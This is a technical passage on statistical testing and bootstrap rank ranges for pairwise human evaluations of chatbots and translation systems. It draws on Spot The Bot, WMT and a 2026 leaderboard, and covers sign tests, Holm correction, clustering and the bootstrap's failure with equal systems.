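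Deriu and colleagues also found that longer segments made the win rates more extreme but less significant. In Dailydialog, the GPT-2 bot's mean win rate rose from 0.75 on the shortest segments to 0.81 on the longest. But ties also became more common, which would cut the decisive judgments per pair from about 25 to 17. For a significant difference, a bot would have to win 18 of 25 (72%) on the shortest segments and 13 of 17 (76%) on the longest.

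### Small counts

The chi-square test is an approximation because it uses a smooth curve, while the number of wins can only change in whole steps. Those steps are large when there are few judgments.

Koehn instead used the sign test, which treats wins like heads in tosses of a fair coin and computes the p-value exactly. The p-value is twice the binomial probability of W or more wins, where W is the larger win count.

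Another remedy is the continuity correction, which Yates, in *Contingency Tables*, introduced in 1934 to make the chi-square test usable with smaller counts. It moves each observed count half a step towards the expected one, so the statistic becomes

χ² = (|W − L| − 1)² / (W + L)

For 60 wins in 100, this gives 19²/100 = 3.61, which is below 3.84, so a result that was barely significant no longer is. The sign test is not significant either, with a p-value of 0.057.

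McDonald (2014), in *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, gives an example with 11 knee injuries, 9 on the right and 2 on the left. The chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.035, while the exact test gives 0.065. The usual rule of thumb allows the chi-square test when every expected count is above 5. Both expected counts here are 5.5, so following the rule would not have prevented the error. McDonald considers the rule a leftover from the days of hand calculation and recommends exact tests for any sample smaller than 1,000.

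Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) come to a different conclusion in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The McNemar test compares two methods on the same cases and counts only those where exactly one succeeds. Its statistic is the same (W − L)²/(W + L). The researchers found that the uncorrected test and a compromise called the mid-p test both performed better than the exact test. The mid-p test works like the sign test but counts only half the probability of the observed result.

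| Wins – losses | Chi-square | With continuity correction | Sign test | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 – 2 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 54 – 46 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 60 – 40 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 61 – 39 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

The choice between the chi-square test and the sign test depends on whether you mind more about separating equal systems or missing real differences. With 100 decisive judgments, 60 wins are significant under the chi-square test, which wrongly separates two equal systems 5.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The sign test requires 61 wins, which lowers that error rate to 3.5% but misses more real differences. With 11 judgments, the error rate is 6.5% for the chi-square test and 1.2% for the sign test, so the sign test is far stricter than its nominal 5%. Some researchers choose the test according to the counts. *Large-scale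 online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares programs that label medical papers, uses mid-p when there are fewer than 20 decisive cases and the plain chi-square statistic otherwise. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, also describes mid-p as a common choice for small and moderate samples.

For most pairs of chatbots, the choice of version makes no difference. With 65 decisive judgments, for instance, the chi-square test and the sign test both require 41 wins for a significant result. But the choice can change the result for a borderline pair, so a paper should specify which version it used. Deriu and colleagues name only a "Chi-square test".

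### Ties in the test

All of these versions ignore ties. The chatbot from the earlier example, with 8 wins, 2 losses and 260 ties, gets χ² = 6²/10 = 3.6, the same value it would get without the 260 ties. Ignoring ties is reasonable if you only want to know which system is better, because a tie favours neither. But it means that a pair with hundreds of judgments can still give the test a very small sample.

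An evaluator can also keep the ties, as Arvan did in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* with 321 early Arena votes between GPT-4 and Claude-v1, then the two leading models. GPT-4 won 37% of the votes, Claude-v1 won 30% and 33% were ties. Arvan scored each vote as +1 for the preferred model and −1 for the other, or zero for both if the vote was a tie, and compared the two sets of scores with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The difference was significant (p = 0.0265).

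The chi-square test gives a different result from the t-test. The percentages correspond to about 119 wins, 96 losses and 106 ties, so χ² = 23²/215 = 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.12. The results differ because the t-test treated the two models' scores as separate samples. Every vote that gives GPT-4 a point takes one from Claude-v1, so the second set of scores is the first with the signs reversed, and the t-test in effect counted each vote twice. Testing GPT-4's 321 scores on their own, with ties included as zeros, again gives a p-value of about 0.12, so keeping the ties makes almost no difference to whether one model is significantly better. Ties matter more for estimating how far apart two models are, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* models them explicitly to fit Arena's votes better.

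The chi-square test assumes that the judgments are independent. Counting votes twice clearly violates this assumption, but so does counting six judgments of the same Spot The Bot conversation separately.

### Testing many pairs at once

At a 5% threshold, a test on two equal systems has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. Spot The Bot ran 6 tests in Dailydialog, 10 in Empathetic Dialogues and 15 in PersonaChat. If no two bots had differed, those 31 tests would have produced about 1.6 false positives on average (31 × 0.05).

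The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of tests. For m independent tests of equal systems, it is 1 − 0.95^m, or 26% for 6 tests, 40% for 10, 54% for 15 and 80% for all 31.

These figures are a worst case for Spot The Bot, because a false positive can only occur when two systems are equal, and most of the bots clearly were not. If only the four pairs with win rates closest to one half were equal, the expected number of false positives would be 0.2. False positives are more common among closely matched systems, and their number grows quickly with the size of the pool. Fifty equal systems form 1,225 pairs and would produce about 61 false positives.

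The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a result must have a p-value below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The chance of at least one false finding is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, which is now no more than 6 × 0.0083 = 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. For the 15 pairs in PersonaChat, the threshold falls to 0.0033, which raises the required χ² from 3.84 to about 8.6, so the same win rate needs more than twice as many decisive judgments to be significant.

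Holm's step-down procedure, published in 1979, gives the same protection at a lower price:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests.
3. If it is below the threshold, call it significant and compare the next one with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That result and all the remaining ones are not significant.

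Suppose an evaluator compares four chatbots and gets these six p-values, all below 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Significant? | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0167 | No |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0250 | No |
| 0.040 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0500 | No |

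Without a correction, all six differences are significant. One remains significant after the Bonferroni correction and three after the Holm correction. The last p-value is below its own Holm threshold, but its difference is not significant because the procedure has already stopped at the p-value of 0.020.

Although the threshold rises as Holm's procedure goes on, the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis stays at or below 5%. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k tests remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k has a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k = 5%. Holm's procedure never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easier to explain.

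With 65 decisive judgments per pair, the choice between Bonferroni and Holm would change one result in PersonaChat. Blender's win rate of 0.68 against KVMemNN has a p-value of about 0.004, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. It is significant under Holm's procedure, because the 11 pairs with smaller p-values all pass first, which raises the threshold to 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The Huggingface bot's win rate of 0.63 against BERT is significant without correction but not under either procedure.

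Deriu and colleagues mention a correction for multiple comparisons only in a separate analysis of how long each bot lasted before workers recognized it, not for the win rates. Evaluators also have some freedom in choosing which tests to correct together. Deriu and colleagues tested the same 31 pairs again for fluency, and again for sensibleness and specificity combined, which makes 93 tests in total. An evaluator who wants to limit false findings within each domain would correct for 6, 10 and 15 tests, while someone searching all the tables for any difference should correct for 93. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results.

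### Reading the result

A confidence interval shows how large a difference a non-significant result leaves open. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval over the usual formula because its coverage is better when a win rate is close to 0 or 1. With z = 1.96 for 95%, the interval is

( r + z²/(2N) ± z × √( r(1 − r)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ) / (1 + z²/N)

The Wilson interval also agrees with the uncorrected chi-square test, excluding 0.5 exactly when χ² is above 3.84. For 54 wins in 100, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.63, so the data are compatible with equal systems but also with one system winning 63% of the time.

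Researchers often write as if a non-significant result meant that two players were equal. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026), which compares computer players of the card game Schnapsen, labels a pairing "Equal" whenever the p-value is 0.05 or more. This does little harm with 10,000 games per pairing, because the label then covers only win rates between about 0.49 and 0.51. With 65 decisive judgments, the same rule would label any win rate from 0.38 to 0.62 "Equal". Deriu and colleagues write that the GPT-2 and BERT bots "perform equally" in both Dailydialog and Empathetic Dialogues, since their ranking ranges overlap. In Empathetic Dialogues the result was 51 to 49, but with so few judgments a true win rate of 0.60 for either bot would also be plausible. In Dailydialog, GPT-2 won 67% of the decisive judgments, which is probably a significant difference.

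A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 20,000 decisive judgments, a win rate of 0.51 gives χ² = 8 and a p-value of 0.005, but few users would notice an advantage that small. The win rate can also exaggerate a difference because it leaves out ties. A chatbot with 24 wins, 6 losses and 780 ties has a win rate of 0.80 and a p-value of 0.001, although judges saw a difference in only 30 of 810 comparisons. Arvan frames the practical question as whether a new model's advantage is large enough to justify replacing the one already in use, which cannot be determined from a p-value alone.

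A significant win rate is also evidence only about the comparison that produced it. In Dailydialog, BERT won 79% of its decisive judgments against the seq2seq bot, but Deriu and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two bots lasted before workers recognized them as bots.

Finally, pairwise tests can leave the overall ranking unclear. With 65 decisive judgments per pair, Blender would not differ significantly from Lost in Conversation, and Lost in Conversation would not differ significantly from KVMemNN, but Blender would be significantly better than KVMemNN. If you treated "not significantly different" as "equal", the first two results would contradict the third. Koehn calls tables of pairwise results "somewhat unsatisfying" because so many pairs remain undecided. In the 2012 French-to-English contest, about 13,000 judgments separated only around 70% of the 105 pairs.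 Koehn instead ranks all the systems together and estimates how much each one's rank could vary.

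## Ranking ranges by bootstrap resampling

To estimate how much each system's rank could vary, Koehn used the slips-in-a-bag method from the coin example, with each slip recording one judgment about one pair of systems. Each new draw of slips gives slightly different win rates and sometimes a different ranking. A system that comes third in nearly every draw has a secure third place, but a single rank would be misleading for a system that comes anywhere from third to seventh.

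### The procedure

1. Draw one judgment at random from all those collected, note it and put it back. Repeat until the new sample is as large as the original one.
2. Compute every system's mean win rate from the new sample and rank the systems.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are 1,000 rankings.
4. For each system, sort its 1,000 ranks from best to worst.
5. Cut 25 ranks from each end.
6. Report the best and the worst of the remaining 950 ranks. This is the ranking range.

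Koehn does not state how large each new sample is. Bojar and colleagues, who adopted the procedure for WMT in 2013, draw as many judgments as they collected. Samples half that size would make the win rates vary about 1.4 times as much, so the ranges would be too wide. The procedure draws single judgments rather than whole conversations or workers, so it treats two judgments by the same person as independent.

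Without the cut in step 5, one unusual resample could set the end of a range, and the ranges would tend to widen as the number of resamples increased. Suppose a system comes second in 10 resamples, third in 600, fourth in 350 and fifth in 40. Cutting the best 25 ranks removes all 10 second places and 15 of the third places. Cutting the worst 25 leaves 15 fifth places, so the range is 3–5.

Bojar and colleagues state the rule differently, as a range that contains the system's rank in at least 950 of 1,000 resamples. In the example, ranks 3 and 4 together account for 950 resamples, so the range could be 3–4. Koehn's rule limits how many resamples are discarded at each end, while this one limits only the total. Papers often describe the two rules as the same. The rules usually give the same range, but can differ for close systems.

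Other scores can replace the mean win rate in step 2. Sakaguchi and colleagues, for example, ran TrueSkill 100 times and dropped each system's two best and two worst ranks, which left 96% of its ranks. They got equally fine-grained clusters with 1,000 runs.

### Two systems

With only two systems, the ranges can be calculated without simulation. If one system won 54 of 100 decisive judgments, its wins in a resample follow a binomial distribution with 100 draws and a probability of 0.54. It gets fewer than 50 wins, and so ranks second, in 18.3% of resamples, or about 183 of the 1,000 rankings. Cutting 25 of these still leaves more than 150, so both systems have a range of 1–2.

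| Wins – losses | Order reversed | Exactly 50–50 | Ranges | Chi-square p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 – 46 | 18.3% | 5.8% | 1–2 and 1–2 | 0.42 |
| 59 – 41 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1–2 and 1–2 | 0.07 |
| 60 – 40 | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1 and 2 | 0.046 |
| 61 – 39 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1 and 2 | 0.028 |

With 60 wins, the order reverses in only about 17 of 1,000 resamples. The cut removes them all, and the ranges separate.

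This result is borderline. The two systems tie in about ten more resamples, and Koehn does not specify how to rank systems with the same score. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the leader comes second in about 22 resamples on average, just under the limit of 25. But that count varies from run to run, and in roughly one run out of five it would exceed 25, giving both systems the range 1–2. Using 10,000 or 100,000 resamples can settle such a case and takes only more computing time.

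The ranges separate at almost the same point as the chi-square test becomes significant, and the formulas show why. Let r be the leader's observed win rate and N the number of decisive judgments. Across resamples, the win rate varies around r with a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)/N). About 2.5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below its centre, so the order reverses in fewer than 2.5% of resamples when

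r − 1/2 > 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N)

The chi-square test requires N(2r − 1)² to exceed 3.84, which is the same as

r − 1/2 > 1.96 × √(1/(4N))

The bootstrap differs from the test only in using r(1 − r) instead of 1/4. At a win rate of 0.60 these are 0.24 and 0.25, so the bootstrap requires a 2% smaller lead to separate two systems. The procedure cuts only 2.5% from each end, but either of two equal systems could happen to lead, so it separates them by mistake in about 5% of samples, like a two-sided test at the 5% level. The error rate is higher when several systems are equal. The "at least 950 times" rule would separate two systems whenever their order reverses in up to 5% of resamples, which corresponds to a 10% test, so 59 wins would be enough.

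The match does not hold with very few judgments, because the data may not contain the variation that the bootstrap is meant to measure. If one system wins all five of its decisive judgments, every resample also contains five wins, so the bootstrap puts it first every time. Yet two equally good systems would produce a 5–0 result, in one direction or the other, 6% of the time. Even a single decisive judgment would separate two systems, since every resample would repeat it.

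### More than two systems

With more systems, a pair's order also depends on how both did against everyone else. For b systems, the difference between the mean win rates of A and B is

d = (2r − 1 + S(A) − S(B)) / (b − 1)

Here r is A's win rate against B, and S(A) and S(B) are the sums of their win rates against the remaining systems. If every pair has N decisive judgments, the standard deviation of d across resamples is approximately

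√( (4r(1 − r) + Σ q(1 − q)) / N ) / (b − 1)

where q stands in turn for each of the win rates that make up S(A) and S(B).

Blender's result against Lost in Conversation in PersonaChat shows the effect. Blender won 56% of the decisive judgments between them, which is not significant with the estimated 65 decisive judgments per pair. If they were the only two bots in the contest, their order would reverse in about one resample out of six. But Blender also did better against the other four bots, with win rates that sum to 3.19, compared with 2.90 for Lost in Conversation. So d = (0.12 + 3.19 − 2.90)/5 = 0.082, with a standard deviation of about 0.038. The order of the mean win rates reverses in only 1.5% of resamples, so Blender is alone in first place.

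Adding more systems can also make two ranges overlap that would otherwise be separate. Suppose A leads B and C, and each of them overtakes A in 2% of resamples, but never in the same resample. If A were compared with only one of them, the two ranges would not overlap. With all three in the ranking, A falls to second place in 4% of resamples, so its range becomes 1–2. B and C each come first in only 2%, which the cut removes, so their ranges begin at 2. A's range now overlaps with both of theirs, even though A still ranks above each of them in 98% of resamples.

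Overlap between ranges is therefore a poor test of whether system A is better than system B. The share of resamples in which A ranks above B is a more direct measure.

### From ranges to clusters

Koehn groups systems into the largest possible number of clusters such that no range in one cluster overlaps with a range in another. The rule has to ask for the largest number because a single cluster containing everything would also satisfy the condition. In practice, the clusters can be found in one pass:

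1. List the systems by where their ranges begin.
2. Put the first system in a cluster.
3. If the next system's range begins at or before the last rank covered by the cluster so far, add it to that cluster. Otherwise start a new one.
4. Continue down the list.

One shared rank is enough to join two systems. A system with the range 3–4 and one with 4–7 belong to the same cluster.

In *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) call a complete order "somewhat bogus" because many entrants used similar methods and the same underlying technology, and because the pairwise results contained cycles. WMT therefore preferred clusters.

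Koehn applied the method to two tasks from the 2012 contest. The English-to-Czech task had 13 systems and about 22,000 judgments, or some 280 per pair, and the systems fell into six clusters:

| Cluster | Systems | Mean win rates | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CU-DEPFIX | 0.660 | 1 |
| 2 | ONLINE-B | 0.616 | 2 |
| 3 | UEDIN, CU-TAMCH, CU-BOJAR, CU-TECTOMT, ONLINE-A | 0.557 to 0.529 | 3–6, 3–6, 3–7, 4–7, 4–7 |
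| 4 | COMMERCIAL1, COMMERCIAL2, CU-POOR-COMB, UK | 0.477 to 0.440 | 8–10, 8–11, 9–11, 9–11 |
| 5 | SFU | 0.362 | 12 |
| 6 | JHU | 0.328 | 13 |

The paper gives 12 as the rank range of both SFU and JHU. The JHU range must be a misprint, because if both systems held rank 12, they would form one cluster, the total would be five clusters, and no system could hold rank 13.

The French-to-English task had more systems and fewer judgments, with 15 systems and about 13,000 judgments, or some 120 per pair. Only the last system stands apart:

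| System | Mean win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSI | 0.626 | 1–3 |
| KIT | 0.610 | 1–4 |
| ONLINE-A | 0.592 | 1–5 |
| CMU | 0.571 | 2–6 |
| ONLINE-B | 0.567 | 3–7 |
| UEDIN | 0.538 | 5–8 |
| LIUM | 0.522 | 5–8 |
| RWTH | 0.510 | 6–9 |
| RBMT-1 | 0.463 | 8–12 |
| RBMT-3 | 0.458 | 9–13 |
| SFU | 0.444 | 9–14 |
| UK | 0.441 | 9–14 |
| RBMT-4 | 0.430 | 10–14 |
| JHU | 0.409 | 12–14 |
| ONLINE-C | 0.319 | 15 |

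### Chaining

The first 14 systems in that table form one cluster, but the data clearly distinguish LIMSI from JHU, since LIMSI's range ends at rank 3 and JHU's begins at rank 12. They share a cluster only because a chain of systems with overlapping ranges connects them. LIMSI overlaps with ONLINE-B, ONLINE-B with RWTH, RWTH with RBMT-3, and RBMT-3 with JHU.

This is common within the cluster. Its 14 systems form 91 pairs, and in 49 of them, slightly more than half, the bootstrap separates the two systems into ranges with no rank in common.

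Chaining also makes the number of clusters unstable. The widest gap in the cluster is between RWTH at 0.510 and RBMT-1 at 0.463. If RWTH's range had ended at 8 instead of 9, and RBMT-1's had begun at 9 instead of 8, the cluster would have split into one of eight systems and one of six. LIMSI and JHU would then have been in different clusters, although the evidence about those two would have been the same.

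More data shortens the chains of overlapping ranges but does not always eliminate them. WMT collected more than 151,000 judgments for its 2013 Russian-to-English task, and one cluster still ran from a system with the range 8–9 to one with 13–15. All eight systems in that cluster shared a place under WMT's official interpretation, although 13 of the 28 pairs had ranges that did not overlap.

The E2E challenge produced an even longer chain. In Dušek and colleagues' ranking for overall quality, the second cluster contains 13 of the 21 systems, with ranges from 2–4 at the top to 11–14 at the bottom. Of the 78 pairs of systems in this cluster, 46 have ranges that do not overlap.

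Every system above a cluster boundary has a better range than every system below it. Membership of the same cluster is much weaker evidence of how two systems compare, because they may be nearly level or may have kept the same order in almost every resample. Readers need the ranges to tell these cases apart, so a paper that prints only clusters leaves out most of the bootstrap results.

### The Spot The Bot ranges

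Deriu and colleagues print both ends of each range, even when they are the same:

| Place | Dailydialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-2: 1–1 | Blender: 1–1 | Blender: 1–1 |
| 2 | BERT: 1–2 | BERT: 2–3 | Lost in Conversation: 2–3 |
| 3 | Seq2seq: 3–3 | GPT-2: 2–3 | KVMemNN: 2–3 |
| 4 | Weak: 4–4 | Seq2seq: 4–4 | Huggingface: 4–4 |
| 5 | | Weak: 5–5 | BERT: 5–5 |
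| 6 | | | Weak: 6–6 |

Most of the bots have a single rank, and each domain has only one cluster, which contains two bots. No chain can form in a cluster of two, so the clusters and the ranges agree here.

Deriu and colleagues ranked the bots with TrueSkill. For the bootstrap, they do not specify the number of resamples, the trimming rule, or whether they drew judgments or whole conversations. Koehn's procedure, applied to the printed win rates with 65 decisive judgments per pair, gives a rough check:

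| Pair | Order reversed | Ranges by Koehn's rule | Printed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender – Lost in Conversation | 1.5% | Separate | Separate |
| Lost in Conversation – KVMemNN | 23% | Overlap | Overlap |
| BERT – GPT-2, Empathetic Dialogues | 1.2% | Separate | Overlap |
| GPT-2 – BERT, Dailydialog | 0.2% | Separate | Overlap |

The PersonaChat ranges match the printed ones. In Empathetic Dialogues, BERT's lead of 0.10 in mean win rate would be enough to separate it from GPT-2, even though judgments between the two split 51–49. A smaller sample could explain the printed overlap, since the ranges would also overlap under Koehn's rule with fewer than about 50 decisive judgments per pair. Sample size explains Dailydialog less well, because the overlap there would require fewer than about 31 decisive judgments per pair, less than half the number that the reported ties suggest. TrueSkill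 may also produce more variable ranks than the mean win rate.

The boundary between Lost in Conversation and KVMemNN is uncertain. When Deriu and colleagues repeated the ranking on random subsets of the conversations, the two bots sometimes shared a cluster, and sometimes Lost in Conversation was alone in a higher cluster than KVMemNN.

Chaining does appear in one of the paper's additional rankings, based on workers' fluency judgments. In PersonaChat, KVMemNN has the range 2–3, Lost in Conversation 2–4, and BERT and Huggingface both 3–5, so all four are in the same cluster. Yet KVMemNN won 70% of its decisive fluency judgments against Huggingface, and their ranges overlap only at rank 3.

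### Two ranges that do not fit together

In Dailydialog, GPT-2 has the range 1–1 and BERT has 1–2, but these ranges cannot both be right under Koehn's rule. The rule removes each bot's 25 best and 25 worst ranks from 1,000 resamples, so BERT must have come first in at least 26 resamples for its range to include rank 1. Only one bot can be first in each resample, so GPT-2 was not first in those 26. Removing GPT-2's 25 worst ranks would leave at least one rank below first, and its range would be 1–2.

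The argument holds if the procedure trims both ends equally, two bots never share a rank, and both ranges come from the same set of resamples. At least one of these conditions must be false, or the table contains an error. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The "at least 950 times" wording, which Dušek and colleagues also use, allows one system's range to include a rank that another system holds alone. If BERT came first 40 times, second 940 times and third 20 times, rank 2 alone would fall short of 950, so BERT's range could be 1–2. GPT-2, with 960 first places, would still have the range 1–1. Something similar may have happened in WMT's 2013 English-to-German task, where the third system has the range 3 and the fourth, with two close rivals just behind it, has 3–5. In Dailydialog, however, BERT would sometimes have to finish behind the seq2seq bot, whose mean win rate is 0.26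 lower, and with 65 decisive judgments per pair that would practically never happen.

The pattern appears three more times in the paper's appendix. GPT-2 and BERT have the same two ranges for fluency in Dailydialog. For fluency in Empathetic Dialogues, BERT has 2–2 and GPT-2 has 2–3. For sensibleness and specificity combined in PersonaChat, Huggingface has 4–4 and BERT has 4–5. The better-placed bot has the single rank every time, so isolated misprints are unlikely. A rule that cut more of the poor ranks than of the good ones would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't confirm that the team used one.

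A cautious reading of the Dailydialog table gives both bots the range 1–2, which is consistent with the text, where they are in the same cluster. On this reading, the printed 1–1 is not good evidence that GPT-2's first place is secure. Its win rate of 0.67 against BERT is better evidence.

### Rank ranges on a 2026 leaderboard

Evaluators still use the bootstrap for ranks, including in tests without pairwise judgments. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes SenseBench, a public leaderboard of 57 language models. Each model reads a sentence with a marked word and chooses the intended meaning from a list of dictionary senses. SenseBench ranks the models by their accuracy on 4,861 such items.

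Here the resampled units are test items, each with every model's answer to it. A resample with many hard items therefore lowers all the scores together, which affects the order less than if items were drawn separately for each model. For each resample, the leaderboard recomputes the accuracies and ranks. Philippov and colleagues define a rank range as the span of positions a system could occupy across the resamples, and the leaderboard gives these ranges for close ranks. Their definition does not mention trimming, so it is unclear how rare a position has to be before the range leaves it out.

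A rank alone would mislead at the top of the paper's leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points, so all three intervals overlap. The three models' rank ranges also overlap on the 307 hardest items, which professional lexicographers had re-examined.

For close pairs, Philippov and colleagues also compute the difference between the two models in each resample, which is more direct than comparing their ranges. GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.68 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.28, which excludes zero even though the two models' separate intervals overlap. However, the p-value of 0.03 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three comparisons. Philippov and colleagues therefore place the three models in one band and leave their order within it undetermined.

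## Equal systems and ranges built from pairwise tests

The bootstrap uses the variation between resamples to estimate the variation between new samples of judgments. This works well for win rates, but Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* that it fails for ranks when systems are equal or nearly equal. The share of resamples in which such a system takes a given rank does not settle at the right value, however many judgments evaluators collect. The main alternative is to build ranking ranges from significance tests between pairs of systems.

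### Two equal systems

Suppose chatbots A and B are equal and receive N decisive judgments. In repeated samples each would come first half the time, so a good estimate of A's chance of coming first should approach one half as N grows. The bootstrap estimate does not:

1. A's observed win rate is 1/2 + Z × √(1/(4N)). Z is A's luck, measured in standard errors, and it follows a standard normal curve.
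2. Across resamples, the win rate varies around that observed value with almost the same standard deviation, √(1/(4N)).
3. A therefore comes first in a share Φ(Z) of the resamples, where Φ(Z) is the area under the normal curve to the left of Z. N has cancelled out.
4. The chance that Φ(Z) falls below some number u is the chance that Z falls below the point with area u to its left, which is u. So Φ(Z) is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1.

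| Decisive judgments | A's wins | Resamples with A first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 55 | 84% |
| 100 | 60 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 98% |

With a hundred times as many judgments, a lead due to chance is ten times smaller as a share of the total, but so is the variation between resamples.

If A and B are equally good, then in 2.5% of samples A comes first in more than 97.5% of the resamples, and in another 2.5% B does. Koehn's procedure therefore wrongly separates them in 5% of samples, whatever the sample size. A 95% range allows this error rate for two systems, so the ranges still work even though the bootstrap gives a poor estimate of A's chance of coming first.

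Exactly equal chatbots are probably rare, and Hall and Miller acknowledge the same of the institutions and genes they had in mind. But nearly equal systems cause the same problem when their difference is small compared with the sampling error. If A's true win rate against B is 0.51, it lies 0.2 standard errors from one half after 100 decisive judgments, 2 after 10,000 and 20 after a million. The two systems therefore behave like equal ones with 100 judgments, while with a million the bootstrap will correctly put A first nearly every time. In between, the ranks still vary from sample to sample, and the bootstrap still misestimates how much they vary.

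### Several equal systems

The term "true rank" is ambiguous when systems are equal. Suppose five chatbots have true scores of 80, 75, 75, 75 and 60. One convention counts the systems with strictly higher scores and adds one, so the three in the middle all have rank 2. Another gives each of the three all of the ranks 2–4, since any of them could take any of those places. A range of 2–3 covers the true rank under the first convention but not under the second, because it leaves out rank 4.

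Under either convention, the problem is mildest with two equal systems. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, show that the bootstrap can miss its intended coverage when there are more than two systems. The observed scores of equal systems differ by chance, and the gap between the highest and lowest grows with the number of systems. Resampling starts from those observed scores, so it reproduces the gap as if the systems really differed.

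The normal curve gives the size of the effect for equal systems whose scores are equally precise:

| Equal systems | Typical gap between highest and lowest score, in standard errors | Resamples that reverse a gap of that size | Samples in which the lowest scorer's range misses rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5% | At least 29% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5% | At least 63% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.4% | At least 92% |

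The last column follows from Koehn's trimming. The lowest scorer can come first in a resample only if it overtakes the highest scorer. If that happens in fewer than 2.5% of resamples, trimming removes rank 1 from the lowest scorer's range. The range is then wrong, because all the systems are equal and rank 1 is a true rank of each. The percentages are minimums because the lowest scorer must also overtake all the other systems. They do not depend on the number of judgments, so collecting more would not help.

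Hall and Miller consider five equal systems, four of which get the same score by chance while the fifth scores one standard error higher. The fifth system's rank would average 3 over new samples, with a variance of 2, but it averages 1.95 over bootstrap resamples, with a variance of 1.4. The bootstrap distribution is therefore off-centre and too narrow. If the fifth system had scored 1.5 standard errors above the others, it would come last in only 1.8% of resamples, and trimming would remove last place from its range, even though it would come last in 20% of new samples.

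With enough data, the bootstrap separates systems whose true scores are clearly different. For a group of equal systems, it also finds the correct set of possible ranks, because each one appears in some share of the resamples. But that share can be 1% where it should be 20%, so trimming can remove ranks that belong in the range. Hall and Miller find that when there are very many closely spaced systems, the ranges have the right order of magnitude but the wrong length.

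### Smaller resamples

Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer judgments for each resample than the evaluators collected. Statisticians call this the m-out-of-n bootstrap, where n is the size of the original sample and m the size of each resample. Smaller resamples vary more, so a lucky lead in the original data matters less. For two equal systems, the share of resamples with A first changes from Φ(Z) to

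Φ(Z × √(m/n))

Suppose A leads an equally good system by 1.96 standard errors through luck alone. A then comes first in 97.5% of full-size resamples, 86% of resamples 30% as large, and 73% of resamples 10% as large. As the ratio of the resample size m to the sample size n approaches zero, this share approaches one half, which is correct for equal systems. But m itself has to stay large, or real differences would disappear too.

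They partly disappear anyway. With full-size resamples, 60 wins in 100 are enough to separate two systems, but with resamples of 30 it takes about 67.

Hall and Miller tested the method on ten simulated systems, five with a true mean of 1 and five with a true mean of 0. Each system should appear equally often in each of its group's five places. With 1,000 observations, resamples of 300 came closer to this even split than resamples of 1,000.

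Choosing m is difficult because the theory requires only that m grow with n while becoming an ever smaller fraction of it. Hall and Miller suggest picking the m that brings the bootstrap's chance of ordering each pair closest to the true chance. The true chance is unknown, so they estimate it with a formula that shrinks small differences towards zero. They admit that the amount of shrinkage is partly arbitrary, but find that the choice of m is not very sensitive to it. The method also assumes that every difference between two systems is either very small compared with the sampling error of the full data or very large compared with that of the smaller resamples. Differences in between can produce wrong results.

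The size of the resamples can greatly affect the width of the ranking ranges. Hall and Miller ranked 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of final exams that earned a credit. Full-size resamples gave 95% ranges that averaged more than 14 places. Their tuning method set the resamples at 35.5% of the original size, which made the ranges 58% longer on average. The widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

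### Counting significant differences

Koehn's paper on ranking ranges also describes a method that needs no resampling. It tests every pair of systems and makes two counts for each system: w, the number of systems that are significantly better, and e, the number that the test cannot distinguish from it. The range is then

w + 1 to w + 1 + e

In Koehn's example, one of 15 systems is significantly better than nine others, significantly worse than two and indistinguishable from three, so its rank range is 3–6.

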